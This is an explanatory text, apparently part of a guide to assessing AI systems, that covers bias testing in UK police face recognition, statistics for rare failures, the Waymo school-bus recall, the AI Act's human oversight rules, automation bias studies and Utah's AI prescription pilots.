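The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, published its *Summary* (2025) of the test on 4 December 2025. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the ministry and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.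 The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold was in use, Wilding and Boffey report. The Home Office stressed that trained officers review every result, and forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

Review by officers doesn't always prevent wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026.

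### How large a difference is acceptable?

The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable if there is no difference between groups, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if it has no consequences for the people affected. The second criterion is easier to meet when the test is small. With 40 volunteers instead of 401, most of the differences would probably not have been significant, and the same software could have passed. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it had bought a replacement algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", which is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

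An equivalence test avoids this weakness. The assessor first sets the largest tolerable difference, say one percentage point in the false positive rate, and the system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is within that limit. A small sample makes passing harder because it widens the interval.

Someone still has to choose the limit. A European standard on bias, prEN 18283, may eventually help. The German standards body DIN lists an English draft dated November 2026. The draft contains concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias from the data or the algorithm's design. Its scope includes bias that is unwanted according to the provider's and deployer's specification of the system, so companies may have to set many of the limits themselves. Following the draft does not yet give providers a presumption of conformity.

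### The latest US figures

In NIST's searches of border-crossing photos, the gap in false positives between groups varied widely by algorithm. One algorithm produced about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which explains only a small part of the difference. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

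More recent figures are similar. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a NIST talk from June, gives results for an algorithm that compares two photos. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched about one pair in 24,000 for those born in Poland and one in 1,550 for those born in Ghana. In September, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that NIST's latest results for such comparisons still differed between groups.

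Missed matches and false matches tend to have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend heavily on photo quality and can occur, for example, when a camera underexposes dark skin. False matches occur even with excellent photos, and one possible cause is that the training data included too few people from a group. Better cameras would therefore help reduce missed matches but do little about false ones.

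A face-search system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the photo, so NIST recommends setting it for the group with the most false positives. The X-ray company, however, could use a lower threshold for portable machines, because the image file can identify the machine. This would find more true cases on those machines but also raise more false alarms. Setting separate thresholds by ethnicity would be legally much riskier, because the system would treat people differently based on a protected trait.

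### When nobody recorded the trait

An assessor can't compare groups that the data do not identify. EU data protection law treats sex and age as ordinary personal data, but ethnicity and health as special categories, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. The AI Act adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias. In the Act's 2024 version, the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, and only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers also had to restrict access to the special-category data and delete them afterwards. The July 2026 amendment widened the exception, but a hospital still can't report results by ethnicity if its patients never gave that information.

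One alternative is to recruit volunteers who describe themselves and consent to the test, as the National Physical Laboratory did. Another is to use a proxy. NIST has no detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth and selects countries with little recent migration from other continents. Country of birth works less well as a proxy in a country like the UK, where many people from ethnic minorities were born there.

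Errors in a proxy for group membership usually make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose there are two equally large groups, the proxy puts one person in five in the wrong group, and these mistakes are unrelated to the system's performance. A true gap of ten percentage points would then appear as a gap of six. A small measured difference is therefore weak evidence of equal performance unless the assessor knows how accurate the proxy is.

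### Equal averages, arbitrary decisions

Suppose the X-ray company trains two versions of its software, and each finds 27 of the 30 portable cases. They have the same detection rate, but each misses a different three patients. Whether the software detects those six cases depends on which version the company releases.

Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that providers should measure it. They propose training many models of similar accuracy, varying both the settings and the training data, and counting how the models classify each person. If *n₁* models say yes and *n₀* say no, the person's conflict ratio is:

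c = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they are evenly split. A hospital could send patients with a high ratio straight to a radiologist, regardless of the released version's output.

The method doesn't need a huge number of models. On data about COMPAS defendants, 500 models disagreed on 48% of the people, compared with 52% for the more than two million models found by an exhaustive search. These percentages include everyone for whom even one model's prediction differed from the rest, so they overstate how often the models were almost evenly split. In the experiment on US employment data, a model counted as comparable if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's 77.6%, so some of the disagreement may come from less accurate models.

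Frohnapfel and colleagues base their legal argument on the Act's requirement that providers document accuracy for "specific persons". The full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that subgroup results are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that their advice to deployers goes beyond what the Act currently requires.

A low conflict ratio also doesn't show that a decision is right. If the X-ray company took its labels from old radiology reports, hundreds of retrained models could all learn to overlook the faint collapses that the radiologists missed.

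## How are rare and difficult cases found and tested?

A random sample with 200 true cases is large enough to estimate how often the X-ray software misses a collapsed lung, but it will include very few unusual patients. Suppose one in 100 true cases is a patient who has had part of a lung removed. The sample will probably contain about two such patients, and has a 13% chance of containing none. Software that missed every one of them could still detect 99% of collapsed lungs overall. An assessor therefore learns little from a test set that mirrors normal use about *edge cases*, the rare or extreme situations at or near the limits of the intended use. The assessor needs either a far larger sample or a way of finding the rare cases directly.

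### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials, or 600 days at a hospital that takes 50 emergency X-rays a day. If the system fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the assessor needs about 47,000 trials in total.

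The trials also have to be independent and come from the intended use. Thirty thousand video frames from one afternoon's drive don't count as 30,000 trials, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The system has to stay the same, so a software update restarts the count unless the provider can show that it doesn't affect the result.

Even then, the bound applies only to the average. A kind of case that occurs once in 20,000 trials has a 22% chance of not appearing in 30,000 trials, and the system could fail on every such case.

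### Ways of finding difficult cases

In a *hazard analysis*, engineers and experienced users take each of the system's tasks and ask what harm would follow if the system did it wrongly, too late or at the wrong moment, and what conditions could cause that. A radiologist would know, for example, that a fold of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. The list they produce can include events that have never happened and so appear in no dataset. But it is limited to what the participants think of, and it doesn't show how often the system fails in the listed situations, so those still have to be tested.

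*Combinatorial testing* looks for conditions that cause failures together. Covering all 160 combinations of machine, position, sex, age band and hospital mentioned earlier would take at least 160 images, but 20 well-chosen images can include every pair of values, such as a portable machine with a patient lying flat. The method comes from testing ordinary software. Rick Kuhn and colleagues reported in 2004 that the software failures they studied needed at most six conditions to coincide, and usually only one or two. A software bug tends to appear whenever its conditions are met, so one test per combination may be enough. But an AI system that misses 20% of portable cases will pass a test with a single portable case four times out of five.

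In a *stress test*, the assessor degrades ordinary inputs step by step. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich did this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), applying 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The test takes little work because the assessor already knows the right answer for each original image, and it shows how quickly performance falls as the damage increases. But artificial noise may not resemble the output of a worn-out X-ray machine. At the highest levels, the damage may also hide a collapsed lung from any radiologist, so that the original label no longer makes sense.

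Simulation can produce situations that are too dangerous to stage or too rare to wait for. A developer can run the same encounter with a child in the road thousands of times, varying the light and the child's speed. The results depend on how well the simulator imitates sensors and people. An assessor can check this by recreating real incidents in the simulator to see whether they end the same way, but a simulator whose pedestrians always behave sensibly will miss failures that occur only when a pedestrian behaves erratically.

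Test data can already contain failures that go unnoticed because nobody looked at the affected group separately. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) found such a group in a public set of chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model scored 0.94 at recognising collapsed lungs in patients who already had a chest tube, but only 0.77 in those who did not. *Automated search* looks for such groups by clustering similar inputs and checking which clusters have many errors. In 2022, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their search method, Domino, on 1,235 groups with known weaknesses, and it correctly identified 36% of them. An assessor therefore can't conclude that a system has no weak groups because a search found none. The search also compares so many groups that some may look weak by chance, so an assessor needs to confirm any it finds on new data. It can't find kinds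 of cases that are missing from the data.

*Out-of-scope detection* identifies, during use, inputs that the system wasn't intended to handle. The age check mentioned earlier is a simple example. If the image file doesn't give the patient's age, software can measure how much the image differs from the training images, or reject it when the model's confidence is low. But a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune generated images that look like static to people but that a neural network classified as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

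The detector needs its own test, which should measure both missed cases and wrong rejections. Suppose it rejects 95% of children's X-rays and 2% of adults', and that one image in 100 is of a child. Among 10,000 images, it will reject 95 of children and 198 of adults, so only about a third of its rejections are right. Wrong rejections do little harm at a hospital, because a rejected image keeps its place in the reading list. But a car that rejects its camera images still has to do something safe. Even when the detector works well, the system may handle the inputs it accepts badly.

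### Should test cases follow real frequencies?

In the technical report *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (September 2026), Wiesbrock argues that combinatorial tests of AI are not valid without information on how often each kind of case occurs. In his example, a system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers with different mixes of pictures measure its accuracy as 94% and 86%. The actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany would give 90.7%. Reweighting the results to match that mix, as with the X-ray machines, would correct either figure.

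Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the operational design domain, the list of conditions under which the system should work. The tester divides the domain into classes and estimates how common each one is. For instance, if three in seven animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the probability that an animal is a black dog is one in seven. Ideally, the tester keeps dividing until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class.

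To test a driverless train, the tester gives the probability of each track, signal and weather condition separately and describes how some depend on others, because nobody could write down the probability of every combination. Algorithms then calculate those probabilities. A program draws test cases at random from the resulting model, so that critical and normal situations both appear as often as they would in use. Wiesbrock concedes that testers with realistic resources can hardly do the subdivision systematically, but says that in his earlier experiments even rough models were significantly better than combinatorial selection.

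If a system passes 96% of a list of combinations, its unweighted score is 96%, but that is not its success rate in use. This doesn't by itself mean that the test set should have the same proportions as reality.

If a person were on the track in one of every 10,000 situations a train meets, a random sample of 10,000 situations would include about one such case. Missing half of these people would raise the system's overall failure rate by only 0.005 percentage points. A tester could instead run 300 independent trials with a person on the track. If the system passed them all, the rule of three would put its failure rate in that situation below 1%, and the situation's contribution to the overall failure rate below one in a million. Establishing that one-in-a-million limit with randomly drawn situations would take about three million trials without a failure.

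Oversampling need not distort the average, because the tester can reweight those 300 trials too. But the average treats every failure alike, so braking for a plastic bag counts as much as hitting someone. Severe situations therefore need their own result and pass mark. A separate pass mark also helps because the frequencies of rare events are hard to estimate. If the tester estimates that a person is on the track in one situation out of 2,000, and that estimate is too low, the contribution to the overall failure rate could be five times higher than expected, but the 1% limit for that situation still applies.

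### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off, and along its entire left side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's system had driven 100 million miles by July and was adding about two million a week, and the agency thought it very likely that other such incidents had occurred.

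In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and explained why some had driven on while waiting for a school bus. The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how they predict what other road users will do. After that change, the feature sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

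The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, also recorded violations by Waymo cars. It had counted 19 since the start of the school year by 20 November, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo. Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that the updates were in place, though some of those cars may not yet have received them. In one case a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving at school travel times. Four days later the head of NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo recalled the software but kept driving because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to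 Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

In December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests with two cars. Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that more violations followed, bringing the total to 24 by mid-January. Waymo described its work with the district as collecting data on light patterns and conditions, so it may not have meant the session as a pass-or-fail test. It would have been a weak test, because even 100 encounters without a violation would have been consistent with a failure rate of 3%, and a car park has none of the traffic of a main road.

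An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the federal accident investigators' preliminary account. A Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin, and its software requested help from a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

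NHTSA opened a second inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent, since the period after the update was longer than the period between the August release and the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

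Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 such passes a year. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, safety researcher Koopman thinks Waymo did far worse than human drivers. He compares 24 violations for a local fleet of 200 cars, or 12%, with roughly 1% for people. But a robotaxi probably meets many more school buses than a private car does, so the comparison should be per encounter. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

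### What the earlier tests had missed

Whatever tests Waymo ran on the August release did not reveal that an old feature and a new prediction method would conflict. The 100 million miles offered little protection because, as Koopman points out, the cars had driven most of them with other versions of the software. Ordinary road testing of the new version could easily have missed the fault too. The cars received twelve citations in about seven weeks while driving two million miles a week, or one citation for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a test drive of a million miles would have a 43% chance of producing none. Citations undercount the incidents, but the calculation shows how a fault that recurs in one situation can barely show up in a per-mile rate.

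A test aimed at stopped school buses would have had a better chance of finding the fault that Waymo described. A hazard analysis could have covered the case where the car moves off while children are still boarding, and Waymo could have replayed recorded encounters with stopped buses in simulation before each release. Out-of-scope detection would not have helped, because handling stopped school buses was part of the cars' intended use.

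There may also have been more than one fault. Koopman says many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed, which doesn't fit Waymo's account of cars that yielded and then set off again. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). The August release can't have caused any violations that happened before it.

Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain until it had a proven fix, with its cars avoiding them where possible and shutting down safely where not. Waymo has since placed similar restrictions on its cars for other hazards. It tightened their weather limits while it worked on a fix for cars that drove into standing water, and all affected vehicles had the new limits by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that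 its cars might enter closed construction zones at speed, according to another NHTSA recall notice.

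## Can a person really overrule the system?

The remote assistant in Michigan could have kept the Waymo car behind the school bus, but gave the wrong answer. When a provider lists human oversight as a safeguard, that claim can be false, just like a claim about accuracy, so an assessor has to test it.

### Five parts to check

*Override authority* is the power, time, information and standing a person has to reject, change or stop what a system does. It has five parts, and if any one of them is missing the person can't overrule the system in practice. The table applies them to the hospital that wants to send home every patient whose X-ray the software does not flag, supposing that it adds a doctor to review those decisions:

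| The person... | Evidence to ask for | How it could fail at this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| sees the case in time | The delay between output and review, and between output and consequence | The doctor opens the image after the patient has left |
| understands it well enough to disagree | The person's results on cases where the system is known to be wrong | The screen shows the word "normal" but not the X-ray |
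| has a working control | A live demonstration of rejecting, correcting and stopping | The doctor changes the result, but the discharge letter has already gone out |
| has permission to use it | Written procedures and interviews with staff | Only the head of department may cancel a discharge, and nobody covers the night shift |
| pays no penalty for using it | Work targets, appraisals and the rules for checking decisions | Every override requires a five-minute form, and the hospital ranks doctors by cases per hour |

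Review time is the easiest part to check. The software leaves 860 of every 1,000 patients unflagged. A doctor who spent one minute per patient checking these images would need more than 14 hours. If the hospital allows two hours, the doctor has about eight seconds per patient.

Penalties for overriding the software are harder to see because they seldom appear in a written rule. Suppose managers review every override but never an acceptance. Accepting the software's output is then safer for a doctor, who can blame the software if the output is wrong but has to explain a mistaken override alone. Managers can reduce this pressure by checking as many acceptances as overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also warns about throughput targets and recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong.

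### Article 14 and automation bias

Under the AI Act's oversight rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds the measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The people responsible for oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

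- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

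The last item requires more than a working stop button, because the system must also stop in a safe state. A car that stops on a railway crossing, for example, is still in danger.

Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains, and to give them the necessary support. Together, Articles 14 and 26 therefore cover understanding, control and permission. Neither mentions the time available for each case or penalties for overriding, although "support" and the requirement that oversight be effective could cover both.

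The Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias, automation bias, but it requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts this duty mainly on providers and doesn't adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. A provider could put a warning in the manual and claim to have met the duty. Experiments give little reason to think a warning is enough. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes one on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable.

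Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A second person helps most if the two work independently. If each misses 60% of false matches, and their misses are unrelated, 36% of false matches will get past both. If both trust the same similarity score, the share that gets past both could be close to 60%.

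### The draft standard on oversight

The public could comment on CEN's draft standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, until 7 October 2026. Like the dataset standard, it isn't final and gives providers no presumption of conformity. Its structure is closer to the five parts than Article 14 is. The CEN draft begins with risk scenarios and the time available to react, and includes clauses on overloaded overseers and on systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. It then divides oversight measures into three categories:

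- retrospective review, where a person checks decisions afterwards
- alert-triggered intervention, where the system or a monitor calls a person in, as the Waymo car did
- continuous monitoring, where a person watches throughout, like a safety driver

Separate clauses cover the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for bringing the system to a safe state. An assessor should try each function, because one can fail while the others work. For example, a bank clerk may be able to reject the next loan decision but not reverse yesterday's.

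The draft also has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. If the testing clause stays in the final version, providers who follow the standard will need evidence about how people behave with the system. Another clause limits the residual risk that a provider can leave to the deployer's oversight measures. Without that limit, a provider could deal with any known weakness by telling the customer to watch out for it.

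### Measuring what a reviewer adds

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer overrides 60 of the 1,000, of which 40 were wrong and 20 were correct. The *override rate* is 6%, and the reviewer has caught 40% of the errors. If the overrides correct all 40 wrong decisions and make the 20 correct ones wrong, the number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 920, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

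Companies often report the override rate because they can count it without knowing which decisions were right. It says little by itself. Here are three reviewers who each override 60 of the same 1,000 decisions:

| Reviewer | Errors overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Share of errors caught | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 40 errors | 40 | 20 | 40% | 92% |
| Picks at random | 6 | 54 | 6% | 85.2% |
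| Never overrides without cause | 60 | 0 | 60% | 96% |

A fourth reviewer who never overrides the system would leave accuracy at 90%, better than the reviewer who picks at random. A low override rate can mean that the system is good or that nobody is paying attention.

Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, *r* the share of those catches that end in the right decision, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then:

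final accuracy = a + (1 − a)·c·r − a·w

In the example, *w* is 20 out of 900, or 2.2%. If only half of the justified overrides ended in the right decision, the reviewer's gains and losses would cancel out and accuracy would stay at 90%.

The formula also shows why oversight gets harder as systems improve. Suppose the same reviewer moves to a system that is 99% accurate, *c* and *w* stay the same, and the reviewer corrects every error they catch. In 1,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects four of the ten errors but wrongly overrides 22 of the 990 correct outputs, so accuracy falls to 97.2%. To improve accuracy, the reviewer would have to be more than 99 times as likely to override an error as to override a correct output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes the related point that organisations use AI systems only if they are very good at their task, which makes the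 remaining errors very hard to detect.

A hospital may be willing to accept more wrong overrides to get more justified ones if a wrong override only keeps a healthy patient waiting for an hour, while a justified one stops someone with a collapsed lung from going home. An assessor should therefore report the number of wrong and justified overrides alongside the final accuracy.

In ordinary work, nobody has a list of the system's errors. A second expert can estimate how many the first reviewer missed by judging a random sample of the accepted outputs without seeing what the system or the first reviewer decided. In the example, 60 of the 940 accepted outputs are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about six errors. Drawing the sample requires a record of every override and acceptance.

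Planting errors is more efficient. The assessor takes past cases with confirmed answers, replaces the system's output with the kind of mistake it really makes, and mixes these cases into the reviewer's normal queue. The software blocks the planted outputs from taking effect. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software adds a fake weapon to the scanner's image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. When a reviewer lets a planted error through, the assessor can ask whether they didn't notice it, had no time or didn't feel free to act.

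Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 8 out of 20, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 22% to 61%, and for 40 out of 100 it runs from 31% to 50%. But planting many errors makes the reviewer more alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers searching simulated baggage missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in 100 did. A test full of errors will therefore overstate how well the reviewer does on an ordinary day. The assessor can instead plant a few errors each week over several months.

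### How people respond to wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, so that the radiologists would trust it. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

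The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong.

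The effect may be a different size in a hospital, because the product was imaginary and a hospital probably wouldn't tolerate three wrong suggestions in ten. The study also compared good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the readers would have done with no advice.

A 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with AI findings and once without. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each experience level included only a few readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias,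 especially given Dratsch's result.

Researchers also need an unaided comparison to measure automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee doctors, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI, and only their unaided error rate could show how often. Another 2026 study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked trainees why they had changed their minds after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say they trusted it over themselves. Trust in the AI was the main reason when they changed only their confidence. An assessor therefore can't assume that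 reviewers who become more confident have looked at the image again.

A study in child welfare had a more encouraging result. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores the software showed with the scores it should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

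The difference probably lies in what the people knew. The hotline staff had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them grounds to doubt a score that didn't fit. The radiologists had only the image to check the suggestion against. The hotline staff were also handling real cases, and the wrong scores they saw came from a fault rather than from a researcher choosing plausible mistakes. An assessor should therefore ask what information the reviewer has that the system lacks.

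*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better at the task than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also lost on decisions but showed more promise on tasks that involved creating something. Current AI systems are better at many tasks than those in the experiments, so there are now more uses where the AI is better than the person and where adding a person tended to lower performance.

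These experiments mostly studied people who made the decisions themselves, with advice from a system. An overseer who steps in only for rare failures has a different job, with even fewer chances to practise.

### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms. An agency can point to the person in charge of checking and leave the algorithm as it is, and that person is easy to blame if something goes wrong.

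The Home Office responded to the racial gap in British police face searches by pointing out that officers review the matches, but nobody had published how many false matches those officers catch. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a specialist named Walter complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

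Green's first step is arguably too general, since the Allegheny staff did recognise faulty scores. The evidence supports the narrower claim that people often fail at oversight when they have little time or no information of their own, and an assessor can check for both conditions.

Defenders of the AI Act can also answer that it doesn't accept oversight as a substitute for a sound system. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and data quality. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise describes oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system, since it can't address every risk. The Act's text supports this answer, but in practice a provider that has trouble meeting an accuracy target has a strong incentive to rely on the reviewer, and the Act doesn't set a share of errors that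 the reviewer must catch.

Another defence of oversight is that it serves purposes other than accuracy. Someone refused a benefit may be entitled to have a person consider the case and answer for the result, even if the software makes fewer mistakes. But accountability also requires real authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a test called tracing, which requires that the system's behaviour lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it, not just to a manager who is responsible in name.

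Green's proposal combines well with the measures described above. A provider that claims a reviewer makes the system safe should publish the share of planted errors the reviewer catches, and an assessor should not count the reviewer as a safeguard until the provider does so.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing how far it can reduce doctors' role in prescribing. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which software prescribes creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photos of their face and answer health questions, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The software can choose only from approved treatments. It must refuse the patient or pass the case to a doctor under certain conditions, which the state calls hard stops. These include pregnancy, severe acne and an age under 18. The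 contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes state rules for the pilot and states that this is not an endorsement of the product.

Doctors' review loosens in three stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe them differently:

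| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent doctors approve every prescription |
| 2 | For 500 patients, the software prescribes and a doctor reviews the results daily | Doctors review the results weekly |
| 3 | Doctors review a weekly sample | Doctors review a monthly sample of at least 10%, and every reported adverse event or disagreement |

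The state says the second stage can begin only after doctors and software agree at least 95% of the time "across hundreds of cases", with no missed hard stops, however many patients the first stage has included. A first stage of 100 patients could supply that many cases only if most patients received several prescriptions.

Doctors' agreement with the software is weaker evidence than it seems. If doctors agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. More importantly, a doctor who sees the software's choice first may simply accept it. If 8% of prescriptions were wrong and doctors accepted half of those and all of the right ones, they would agree with the software 96% of the time, about the figure Nolla reports from its earlier cases. To justify the first step, the company should have one of the two doctors choose a treatment before seeing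 the software's, and should plant wrong prescriptions to find out how many the other doctor catches.

The choice of measure can also decide whether a system passes. An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's software renew existing prescriptions. In its first five months, the company's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The first figure would fall short of the 95% that Utah describes for pilots like Nolla's, while the second would meet it.

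The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to that pilot, arguing that every refill calls for clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. In April it asked the state to suspend the programme, but the state declined. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor still reviewed every refill. That argument holds only if the doctors catch the software's mistakes, and an agreement rate can't show whether they do.

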